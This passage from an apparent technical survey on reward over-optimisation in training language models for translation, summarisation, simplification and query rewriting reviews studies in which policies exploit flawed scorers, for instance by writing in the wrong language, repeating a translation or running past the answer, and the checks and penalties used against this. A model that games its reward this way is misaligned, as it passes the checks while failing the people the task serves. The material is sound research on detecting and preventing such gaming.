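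They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge of true quality. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on $M$ of its comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain from best-of-n, a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a straight line in $M$ explained only 57.1%. The first two fits are too close for this test to separate them well, but the advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer with larger proxies.

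Extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns whichever of the two logarithmic curves is right, but this conclusion depends on an idealised kind of training. Aouad and colleagues used the formula for the best policy to select or reweight samples from a fixed model, rather than training a policy on the proxy. They left tests with human preferences to later work.

### Light and heavy tails

A tight KL limit keeps the policy's behaviour similar on average, but it doesn't always limit the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the outcome depends on how often the scorer makes enormous errors. They write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential,

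$$\lim_{t\to\infty}e^{\lambda t}\,P(X>t)=\infty\quad\text{for every }\lambda>0.$$

If it shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, the distribution is light-tailed. The normal distribution is one example.

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that reward within that limit. If the true value is light-tailed, so that the huge rewards come from errors in the proxy, such a policy can be almost no better than the reference policy.

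The proof builds the policy directly. It takes all outputs that score above some large $t$ and raises their total probability to $c/t$, leaving the others in proportion. These outputs score at least $t$, so they add about $c$ or more to the average reward. The divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks to nothing as $t$ increases.

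For instance, let $P(U>t)=t^{-3}$ and $c=10$. At $t=10{,}000$, the policy writes an output with $U>t$ once in a thousand times. This raises the average reward by at least about 10, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only 0.02 nats. The true value hardly changes, because the other 999 outputs are as good or bad as before. With an exponential tail, $P(U>t)=e^{-t}$, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

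The second half of the theorem is more encouraging: if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the average true value without bound. When the tails are light enough for $Z$ to be finite, the formula for the best policy shows why. The factor $e^{U/\beta}$ splits into $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$. Because the error is independent of the true value, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of true values, and training selects for true value exactly as if there were no error.

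Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. The smaller model's rewards for random strings of tokens looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's rewards also looked roughly normal for text from a chat model, but the shape of their distribution was unclear for random strings.

They also searched for token sequences that the Starling reward model scores too highly. The highest score they found was 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. That sequence was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the starting model, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. They searched only a tiny part of the possible texts, but found nothing like a heavy tail.

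Most rewards for rewriting can't have heavy tails. Neither BERTScore nor a classifier's probability can exceed 1, so a rare output can't raise the average without limit. Ordinary over-optimisation can still happen, as the three-rewrite example shows with scores that are all below 1. The assumption that error is independent of quality fails in that example, because the output with the largest error is also the worst.

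Kwa and colleagues give the same explanation for the falls that Gao and colleagues observed. They add that the problem can occur even when errors average zero at every level of quality. If errors are large only for mediocre outputs, a very high score is more likely to come from a mediocre output with a large positive error than from an excellent one. They conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so well.

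### Faithful summaries under two penalties

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used the penalty to protect qualities that their reward did not measure. They trained models to summarise BBC articles in one sentence. The reward was a classifier's log-probability that the summary follows from the article. A sentence copied from the article would score well, and so would a vague summary that leaves out any detail that might be wrong.

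They gave the classifier's reward a weight of $1-\alpha$ and the KL term a weight of $\alpha$. If $P$ is the classifier's probability that a summary follows from its article, the best policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;P(y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}.$$

The exponent is 9 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 4 at $\alpha=0.2$. The odds of a summary with $P=0.5$ relative to a fully supported one therefore fall by a factor of 512 in the first case and 16 in the second. Two summaries with $P=1$ keep the odds they had under the reference policy, so copying a sentence has no advantage over writing a good summary in new words if the classifier gives both $P=1$.

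Roit and colleagues compared the two settings with the starting model, all at 11 billion parameters. For each of 100 articles, three people rated every summary, answering yes or no to each question. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap of single words between a summary and the human reference summary.

| Summaries | Supported (classifier) | ROUGE-1 | Length (tokens) | Supported (people) | Covers the main point | Concise |
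|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.9% | 45.3 | 21.7 | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 44.8 | 20.1 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 41.8 | 17.7 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |
| Human reference | – | – | – | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |

The model with the weaker penalty did better on all three human measures. Choosing between the two models by ROUGE would have meant keeping the stronger penalty and the worse summaries. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of $\alpha$, because the model with the weaker penalty also sampled at a higher temperature (1 instead of 0.3).

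Neither model copied long passages, but both learned to leave out details. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose classifier label had changed during training with $\alpha=0.2$, and 27 had dropped a detail such as a place, a time or the reason for an arrest. Readers evidently didn't mind these omissions, at least in single-sentence summaries.

The classifier also accepted 94.7% of the test summaries from the more weakly penalised model, while people found only 56.6% of their sample supported. Most of the remaining errors were added names, numbers, places or job titles, and the classifier had accepted most of the summaries that contained them. Even so, human ratings rose along with the reward, so in these two settings the score was imperfect but still useful, and there was no sign that training had passed the peak.

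The same penalty failed with a much smaller model of 220 million parameters, which learned to raise the classifier's score by writing summaries half as long as the references. The penalty can preserve only the qualities that the reference policy already has. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger reference policy gives uninformative summaries a lower probability, so the penalty discourages them more.

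### Rewriting a text before translation

Lyu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to rewrite sentences so that another model would translate them better. The reward was the change in xCOMET, a learned metric, when the translator worked from the rewrite instead of the original. They added a KL penalty with $\beta=0.04$ to discourage nonsense that exploits the metric.

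This choice of reward matters because an unchanged copy produces the same translation and so receives a reward of exactly zero. The reward is negative if a rewrite makes the translation worse and positive if it improves it.

The trained models copied the source in only 6% and 8% of cases for the two translators that Lyu and colleagues examined most closely. Models trained instead to imitate the best rewrites from a large sample copied it in 90% and 76% of cases, although unchanged sentences made up only 10% and 14% of their training examples. Most helpful rewrites change just a few words, and imitation gives every token equal weight, so a model that copies the whole source still gets nearly every token right.

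After reinforcement learning, the model's edits were small and often sensible. One rambling sentence contained the phrase "30 days or whatever", and the translator left "whatever" in English in its Chinese output. The model changed the phrase to "30 days or something", and the translator then produced fluent Chinese.

With Gemma 3 as the translator, xCOMET rose from 49.2 to 50.0 out of 100. GEMBA, which prompts a language model to list translation errors and gives lower scores to better translations, fell from 8.7 to 7.4. GEMBA wasn't part of the reward, so its improvement for all six translators is fair evidence that the gains didn't come merely from exploiting xCOMET. But Lyu and colleagues had no human ratings. They also report no run without the penalty, so the design of the reward may have done more than $\beta$ to prevent exploitation.

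### Faults in the starting model

In Pang and colleagues' translation experiment with BLEURT, a larger $\beta$ didn't stop the repetition. One likely reason is that the reference policy was already prone to it. Pang and colleagues note that models trained only to imitate human text can give high probabilities to repetitive output and to translations that are far too short. The penalty increases as a policy moves away from the reference policy, and repetition may not move it very far.

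Suppose the exploit in the three-rewrite example starts at 10% instead of 1%, with the near-copy at 30% and the good rewrite still at 60%. At $\beta=0.2$, the exploit's share rises to 31%, and the mean true value falls from 0.69 to 0.58. When the exploit started at 1%, the mean true value rose under the same penalty.

A model can keep copying in the same way even when helpful rewrites earn a higher reward. Suppose the reference policy of Lyu and colleagues had been the imitation-trained model that copied 90% of the time. By the formula for the best policy, helpful rewrites would need to score about 0.09 higher than copies on xCOMET's 0-to-1 scale just to become as common. The average gain from their actual training was about 0.01. Someone who sees a trained model return most posts unchanged might blame the similarity score when the cause is the penalty.

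The BBC summaries have this problem too. People found few of the human references supported by the articles, because the references are the journalists' opening sentences, which often contain facts that appear nowhere else in the article. The starting model had learned from them to add facts that weren't in the article. A stronger penalty kept the policy closer to the starting model and so preserved more of this habit, which probably explains part of the gap between the two settings.

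*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case in which the penalty lowered accuracy. The models trained against a checker that accepted some wrong answers along with the right ones. In one setting, training without a penalty was enough to make the wrong answers rarer. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it kept the policy close to the starting model's mixture of right and wrong answers.

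One response is to replace the reference policy from time to time with the current one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) finds that such resets lead training to flatter regions, where small changes to the model's parameters have little effect on the reward and the reward model is more accurate. The paper also proposes penalising large gradients to steer training towards these regions directly, and reports better results than with a KL penalty in several kinds of task. However, after each reset the KL penalty no longer counts the distance the policy has already moved, so if the policy has begun to exploit the scorer, the new reference policy will exploit it too.

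## Adding checks that close known loopholes

To find which flaw a policy exploits, designers train it against the plain score and read the outputs that scored suspiciously well. They then write a test that detects the fault in those outputs, cut the reward of any output that fails the test, and train again. The test may only need to count words, compare the output with the source or identify its language.

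### Length and language limits in translation

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used quality estimation models as rewards for translation. In its best-of-8 training loop, each new version of the model learned from the highest-scoring of eight translations of each source.

One Chinese source text was a heading about the rule for drinking Red Label whisky. The scorer, a version of COMET-QE, gave a correct English translation 2.84. It gave 5.60 to a translation that added five pieces of advice, such as never drinking alone, and 4.58 to a translation into German. Translations of the wrong length or in the wrong language were uncommon early in training but could become much more common later.

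The remedy tests for both faults. For a source $x$ and a translation $y$, the corrected reward is

$$r^{+}(x,y)=\begin{cases}r(x,y)-P & \text{if } |y|/|x|\notin[L,U]\text{ or }y\text{ is in the wrong language}\\[2pt] r(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $|y|/|x|$ is the length of the translation relative to the source, and the second test uses a language detector. He et al. set the penalty $P$ to infinity, so a translation that failed either test could never outscore one that passed both.

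They trained two starting models with three different scorers on two sets of languages, one with plenty of training data and one with little. The table gives BLEURT scores for one of the worst cases, a 1.3-billion-parameter translation model on the languages with little data.

| Direction | Before training | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
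| Ukrainian to English | 62.7 | 33.2 | 67.0 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 61.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
| Average | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

Average BLEURT fell by 18.0 points without the rules and rose by 6.6 with them, as rounded in the paper. The other evaluation metric, COMET, would not have revealed the failure, because it rose by 2.4 points even without the rules. For Czech to Ukrainian, the model trained without the rules scored slightly higher on COMET than the one trained with them (73.8 against 72.0).

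The rules made little difference where they weren't needed. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, trained on the same languages with the same scorer, reached 69.6 on BLEURT without the rules and 69.5 with them. But they didn't help the smaller model when it was trained with a different scorer on the languages with plenty of data. Its BLEURT fell from 61.2 to 61.0 without the rules and to 60.5 with them. He et al. suspect that it was exploiting faults that neither rule covers, possibly invented content, for which they had no reliable test.

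Professional translators also compared translations from the LLaMA-2 model before and after it was trained with the rules. They rated the trained model's translations as good or better in 92.5% of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English. These results support the training as a whole but provide little evidence about the effect of the rules, because the translators didn't see output from a model trained without them.

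### How one patch opened the next loophole

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) needed four components to make one metric usable as a reward. They wanted to improve translation into languages with few human translations, so they trained on source texts alone. Their method, WALAR, starts from MetricX-24, a quality estimation model whose scores they put on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is best.

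The training data for MetricX-24 already contained artificial bad translations meant to close the metric's loopholes (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024, *MetricX-24*). These included empty translations, random words, fluent sentences unrelated to the source, and translations with part of the text missing. In a test where the metric also saw a reference text, adding these examples raised the share of empty translations that it ranked below good ones from 51% to 94%, and the share of translations with missing text from 69% to 96%.

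Their list didn't include text in the wrong language or a copy of the source, and MetricX gave both high scores. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues report that MetricX gives a perfect score to a source sentence repeated word for word. In one of their examples, the task was to translate a French sentence into German. An Italian translation scored −0.35 and a French paraphrase −0.37, both close to perfect.

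A model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to exploit a stranger loophole by writing its translation twice, and by the end it did so every time. The larger models didn't learn to do this. MetricX-24 can score a translation with or without a reference text, and Liu, Ouyang and colleagues think it treated the second copy as a reference that agreed perfectly with the first. Juraska and colleagues had built in this flexibility so that the metric could learn to discount poor references.

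The larger models had other problems. When the 8-billion-parameter model LLaMAX was trained on MetricX alone, the share of its translations in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%.

The second component, *word alignment*, checks that the translation covers the source and adds nothing. A multilingual model gives each token a vector, and the program pairs source tokens with translation tokens that have similar vectors. If it finds $|WA|$ pairs between $m$ source tokens and $n$ translation tokens, precision is $|WA|/n$ and recall is $|WA|/m$. The score is their F1, which simplifies to

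$$r_{\text{wa}}=\frac{2\,|WA|}{m+n}.$$

Suppose a source has 10 tokens and the program finds 9 pairs. A 10-token translation scores 0.90. If the model adds a six-token aside that matches nothing in the source, the score drops to 0.69.

Word alignment doesn't check which language the translation is in, so a fluent Italian version of the French sentence could still score well. The third component is therefore a language detector, GlotLID. Word alignment also let the policy raise its score by leaving some words untranslated, because a source word copied into the translation matches itself very well. GlotLID often missed such mixed-language text. The fourth component, MaskLID, finds the foreign segments and masks them, so copied words no longer count towards the alignment score.

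The full reward is

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if }y\text{ is in the wrong language}\\[2pt] r_{\text{qe}}(x,y)+20\,r_{\text{wa}}(x,y') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $r_{\text{qe}}$ is the MetricX score and $y'$ is the translation after masking. An output in the wrong language gets the lowest reward that any translation can get. In the right language, full word alignment is worth 20 points, almost as much as the whole range of MetricX.

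The next table shows how the components affected LLaMAX's results. The last two columns cover translation out of the main test languages. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that splits all languages into tokens in the same way, and xCOMET here gives the minimum score to any output in the wrong language.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length (tokens) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
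| MetricX alone | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| Full reward | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| Human reference | 0.00% | 62.0 | – | – |

The language check fixed most of the problem, but spBLEU stayed below its starting value until the reward also included word alignment. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues attribute the low spBLEU to added content. Average length can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model wrote even longer translations and had a higher spBLEU. They report no run without MaskLID, so its separate effect is unknown. They also measured language with GlotLID, the same detector used in the reward, so their results would tend to miss any GlotLID errors that the policy had learned to exploit.

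Liu, Ouyang and colleagues had to choose between metrics when setting the weight on word alignment. On a validation set, raising the weight from 0 to 5 increased spBLEU from 12.88 to 18.32 and xCOMET from 73.58 to 73.99. Raising it further to 20 increased spBLEU to 19.71 but lowered xCOMET to 72.53. At 25, each metric either fell sharply or reached its lowest value. They chose 20 because they trusted spBLEU more. It isn't a neural metric, so training on MetricX is less likely to inflate it.

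Native speakers compared the full method's translations with those of the untrained LLaMAX. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases and the untrained one in 24%, with 34% ties. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51%, 10% and 39%. This is good evidence that the full method improved translation in two difficult language pairs, but it doesn't show how much each of the four components contributed.

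The 8-billion-parameter model drifted into the wrong languages despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. All the runs in the comparison used the same settings, but the paper doesn't give the coefficient for the small model that repeated itself. A coefficient of 0.01 is weak because GRPO standardises the rewards. By the formula for the best policy, an advantage of one standard deviation would multiply an output's odds by $e^{100}$. A much larger coefficient might have prevented the drift, but perhaps most of the improvement too.

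### Outputs that run on past the answer

Text simplification has a loophole in SARI, a standard metric that compares the edits in an output with those in a human simplification. SARI looks at which word sequences the model added to the source, which it kept and which it deleted:

$$\text{SARI}=\frac{100}{3}\big(F_{\text{add}}+F_{\text{keep}}+P_{\text{del}}\big).$$

The first two terms are F1 scores, and the last is the precision of the deletions.

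Suppose the source is "Physicians administered the drug" and the human version is "Doctors gave the drug". If the metric counts only single words, the output "Physicians gave the drug" makes one of the two correct additions and scores 82. If the model then continues with "Doctors gave the drug", it has made both additions and the score rises to 93. The longer output is worse because it says the same thing twice.

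*Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model often failed to stop, and that its outputs frequently scored higher with the surplus text than after the researchers cut it. The extra text could lower the deletion score, but it also gave the model more chances to match the human version.

The researchers added a length penalty alongside the penalty for copying the source. If the output is $\Delta L$ words longer than a human version of $L_{\text{ref}}$ words, the length factor is

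$$P_{\text{len}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\Delta L\le 5\\[2pt] e^{-4\,\Delta L/L_{\text{ref}}} & \text{if }\Delta L>5,\end{cases}$$

and the whole reward is

$$R=\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\text{SARI}}{100}-P_{\text{copy}}\Big)\cdot P_{\text{len}}.$$

Here $P_{\text{copy}}$ is the 0.5 deduction for repeating the source.

The length factor cuts the reward sharply once an output passes a certain length. If the human version has 20 words, an output of 25 words keeps its full reward, one of 26 words keeps 30%, and one of 40 words keeps 2%. During training, the share of outputs that triggered the penalty fell from almost 50% to between 0 and 5%. There was no comparison run without the penalty, but it seems unlikely that training on SARI alone would have stopped the model from writing overlong outputs.

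Better stopping didn't always lead to better scores. The researchers trained separate models on ASSET, an English simplification dataset, and on machine translations of it into Catalan and Spanish. They tested each model in Catalan, on translated ASSET sentences and on iDEM, a harder set of 304 sentences simplified by experts. The table gives their SARI scores.

| Training data | ASSET in Catalan | iDEM |
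|---|---|---|
| None | 47.75 | 43.31 |
| Catalan | 50.42 | 42.82 |
| Spanish | 49.77 | 42.47 |
| English | 50.41 | 44.50 |

On the harder set, only training on the original English data brought a statistically significant gain, of 1.19 points (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 2.20). The true gain may therefore be very small. The ASSET results are less reliable because the same source sentence could appear in both the training and test data with different human-written versions.

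SARI is also a poor measure of this fix. If surplus text raised the untrained model's score, a model that stops before adding it loses that undeserved gain. This could explain some of the apparent failure of the Catalan and Spanish versions on iDEM. Human ratings would have shown whether it does, but the Catalan study had none.

A program can also easily detect repetition within a text. In translation training, *PEGRL* (2026) gives any excessively repetitive or endless output a total reward of −1. *Translation with Thought* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measures repetition as the share of repeated 20-token sequences, but applies the penalty to the reasoning the model writes before translating. A similar test on the translation itself might have caught the repetitive output in Pang and colleagues' BLEURT experiment.

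### Returning the text unchanged

Copying the source is the easiest fault to detect but the hardest to judge. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to rewrite search queries. A useful rewrite might add the name Elon Musk to a question about where the CEO of SpaceX was born. The reward was NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank nearer the top of the first ten results.

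When Wang and colleagues reproduced earlier methods, the rewriting models tended to return the original query. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the original queries scored 0.663. Even sensible rewrites often scored lower. The team attributes this partly to search models that had trained on the same benchmarks and become sensitive to the exact wording.

Their term for this, "reward hacking", fits poorly. A copied query scores well because it finds the right documents, which is what a user wants, whereas the wrong-language translations scored well because MetricX misjudged them. The problem with copying is that the model starts doing it consistently before it has tried enough alternatives to find the better ones.

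They changed the instructions to encourage the model to try different rewrites, whereas earlier instructions had told it to leave a query alone if it couldn't improve it. They also subtracted a fixed amount from the reward whenever the output was identical to the query. The paper gives this amount as 0.05 in the text and 0.02 in the comparison below.

| Setting | NDCG@10 | Queries changed |
|---|---|---|
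| Instruction to keep good queries | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Instruction to explore | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| Instruction to explore, with penalty | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The new instruction accounted for nearly all of the drop in copying. The penalty removed most of the remaining copies, but search results got slightly worse, by 0.002, which could easily be noise. Wang and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. They suggest that some of the copied queries were already as good as they could be, and the penalty forced the model to change them anyway.

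Lyu and colleagues avoided an explicit copy penalty by rewarding only the improvement over the unedited sentence. In GRPO and similar methods, subtracting the unedited sentence's score doesn't change how much weight each rewrite gets in training, because it lowers every reward in the group equally. A copy is therefore discouraged only when the group contains rewrites that lead to better translations. If a sentence needs no change, a copy can still earn the highest reward.

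### Correct outputs that fail a test

A rule takes little compute, and anyone can read it and see what it forbids, so its mistakes are easier to find than a neural scorer's, though not necessarily rare. In He and colleagues' translation experiments, the allowed length range covered only the most common 50% of length ratios in the human training data. If that means half of the human translations, the other half would have failed the test. The range still worked well in most settings, probably because one of the eight candidates usually fell inside it. But a source text that needs an unusually long or short translation would rarely get one.

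The copy rule in the Catalan study does not penalise the model for copying a sentence that the human simplifier also left unchanged. This exception can hardly ever have applied, because the researchers had filtered out training pairs in which the simplification was nearly identical to the source. A model trained this way gets no reward for leaving an already simple sentence alone, so it may make needless changes when used on text that mixes simple and complex sentences.

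Exact-match rules are also easy to evade, since a policy can avoid the whole penalty by changing one comma. In the *SAGE* experiment, 99.8% of queries changed, but that figure would include any edits this small. ParaScore avoids this problem by measuring how much the text changed, but this requires a threshold, and the right threshold varies by source.

The right size for a penalty depends on the training method. An infinite penalty works for best-of-8 selection, which uses only the highest-scoring output. In GRPO it would make the group's average meaningless, and even a large finite penalty can outweigh the differences between acceptable outputs. Suppose seven translations earn about 11 points under the WALAR reward and the eighth gets −25 for being in the wrong language. The group's standard deviation is then about 12, so two good translations that differ by 2 points get training weights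 only 0.17 apart. In a group with no failures and a standard deviation of 2, the weights would be 1 apart. While failures are common, the model mostly learns to avoid them and learns little about which of the acceptable translations is best.

Checks can also limit where a method can be used. Word alignment needs text divided into words, so Liu, Ouyang and colleagues left out target languages written without spaces, apart from Chinese. Language detectors, as He and colleagues point out, are least reliable for languages with very little text. Those are often the languages for which designers most need to train without human translations.

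Designers can only write a rule for a fault that somebody has noticed. Combining metrics requires less work from them. Ye and colleagues found that training on a COMET-type metric alone led to vague paraphrases and copied source words, so they added BLEU to the reward instead of writing a test for each fault.

### Retraining the scorer on new outputs

Designers can also repair the scorer itself. MetricX-24 does this by training on artificial bad translations, which nobody has to rate because the designers already know, for example, that an empty translation deserves the worst score. A few such examples were enough, with one per category for every 100 ordinary ratings in the first stage of training and one for every 5,000 in the second. But like a rule, this method covers only faults that the designers have thought of.

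Designers can instead have people rate the policy's current outputs, then add those ratings to the scorer's training data. The bad examples in that data then include the policy's exploits. A rater who sees a hotel review in place of a translation will give it a low rating without needing a rule about hotel reviews.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy to follow general instructions. In each round, the policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, standing in for human raters, picked the better answer in each pair. A much smaller reward model learned from these choices, and the policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps of PPO.

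Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, and the true score rose. For most versions of the method the gains tailed off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every version. The best results came from training each new scorer on the comparisons from all the rounds so far. A likely reason is that a scorer trained only on the latest outputs may have no examples of a trick that the policy stopped using two rounds earlier, so the policy could return to it.

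These are small models with simulated ratings, and following instructions is a different task from rewriting. A large model's ratings are also as consistent at the thousandth comparison as at the first, while those of tired human raters may not be. In translation, *RIVAL* (2025) proposes iterative, adversarial training, but Wolf and colleagues' evidence is more useful here because they measured over-optimisation directly and repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

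The main objection to collecting new human ratings in every round is the cost. A thousand comparisons per round is far fewer than direct human scoring would need, but a language check costs almost nothing. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also tries to keep the scorer current, but by giving it the policy's internal activations as they change during training. In the paper's example of the problem, a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

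Retraining the scorer doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. Wolf and colleagues found that policies carried over from one round to the next often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Starting each round from the original model was more reliable, but it also discarded useful progress from earlier rounds.

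## Checking the result with measures that were not the reward

A rising reward doesn't show that the rewrites improved, however carefully designers built the reward. In over-optimisation the reward keeps rising by definition, so its curve looks much the same before and after quality peaks. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs on medical and science questions, the training reward was highest at or next to the last checkpoint (a saved version of the model). But with the weak scorer, the score from their independent panel had peaked around the middle of training.

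Designers evaluate with a metric that wasn't part of the reward. This works only if the two metrics fail in different ways, and even an evaluation metric can fail to detect a collapse in quality. In translation experiments by He and colleagues, COMET rose during such a collapse while BLEURT fell.

### Errors that two metrics share

Suppose the reward is $M=Q+S+E$, where $Q$ is true quality, $S$ is an error that the evaluation metric shares, and $E$ is an error that it doesn't. The evaluation metric is $M'=Q+S+E'$. If all these parts are independent and normally distributed, selecting outputs that gain $m$ points of reward brings average gains of

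$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{\operatorname{Var}(M)}\,m\ \text{ in quality}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)+\operatorname{Var}(S)}{\operatorname{Var}(M)}\,m\ \text{ on the evaluation metric.}$$

With equal variances, when the reward rises by 3 points, quality rises by 1 and the evaluation metric rises by 2. If the reward and the evaluation metric shared no error, the evaluation metric would rise by 1, the same as quality.

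Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, measured this problem in translation. They call it *metric interference*, which occurs when people use the same metric, or a related one, both to produce translations and to evaluate them. Their main experiment used minimum Bayes risk decoding. A 7-billion-parameter model sampled 20 translations of each sentence. A program then scored each translation with a metric, using the others as reference texts, and kept the one with the highest average score. The table gives the results for English to Chinese.

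| Selected with | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 1.29 |

When translations were selected with COMET, chrF fell by 3.5 points and BLEURT fell slightly, even though CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX all seemed to confirm an improvement. Pombal and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that when COMET rises by more than one point, people would normally prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time, but they expect that figure to be too high here. The fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because chrF also penalises good rewording.

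The distortion is clearer in individual translations. When Pombal and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter model with the 7-billion one, both without selection, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of the translations. When they compared the smaller model with and without COMET selection, the two metrics disagreed on about 33%, usually with COMET rising when chrF did not. Even where chrF stayed level, COMET tended to rise. Selecting with BLEURT, which has a correlation of 0.75 with COMET across individual translations, also inflated COMET, but less.

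Human ratings show the same pattern. In a 2024 translation competition, a system that selected its outputs with COMET ranked first on automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs, but not in the human ratings.

Interference was milder when metrics only chose the training data. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model repeatedly, each time on 80,000 examples picked from a pool of 10 million by a different quality estimation metric. Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on the examples it had picked. Most metrics of every kind also rated these models above one trained on random examples, so the improvement was probably real, but the scores couldn't show which metric picked best. They left training directly on preferences to later work. Reinforcement learning applies far more pressure than picking from 20 candidates, so its distortions could well be larger.

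### Correcting the distorted metric

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction, MINTADJUST, that estimates the COMET score a translation would normally get, given its scores on other metrics. They trained a random forest (an average of many small decision trees) to predict COMET from chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX, using translations that were not selected with COMET. For translations that were, they replace the real COMET score with the prediction.

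To test it, they measured how well each metric ranks pairs of translation systems. For systems $i$ and $j$, let $p^h_{ij}$ be the p-value for people preferring $i$, and $p^m_{ij}$ the same for the metric. Soft pairwise accuracy is the average of

$$1-\left|\,p^h_{ij}-p^m_{ij}\right|,$$

so a metric loses points for being confident where people are undecided, as well as for a wrong order.

| Metric | All pairs | Pairs of strong systems |
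|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Every pair includes the system that selected with COMET. The correction made no real difference overall and helped slightly among strong systems. Switching from COMET to another single metric didn't help at all, which is more useful for designers to know. One of the 18 versions of MINTADJUST compared reached 0.866, but it was identified with the same human ratings that produced the figure, so some of its advantage may be luck.

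### Language models as judges

Designers now often use a large language model as a judge, both to supply rewards and to evaluate the result, and these judges are open to the same interference. When Pombal and colleagues used the judge Prometheus 2 to select Chinese-to-English translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06. A second judge, InstructScore, also gave slightly better scores, but the COMET and chrF scores fell.

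The judge experiment closest to rewriting is an older one, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024). GPT-3.5 edited college application essays over five rounds, following feedback and scores from another copy of GPT-3.5. Three people rated each version using the same criteria. The judge's score rose and stayed high, but the human ratings fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings was smaller with GPT-4.

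No training took place, so the editor drifted towards the judge's errors through feedback alone. A third copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the earlier rounds, gave scores close to the human ones, so a judge from the same model was a usable check in this case. Such a check is less likely to work after reinforcement learning, which can exploit errors that the judge makes even without seeing earlier rounds.

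A panel of judges from different developers should be safer, but Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found less independence than the number of judges suggests. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

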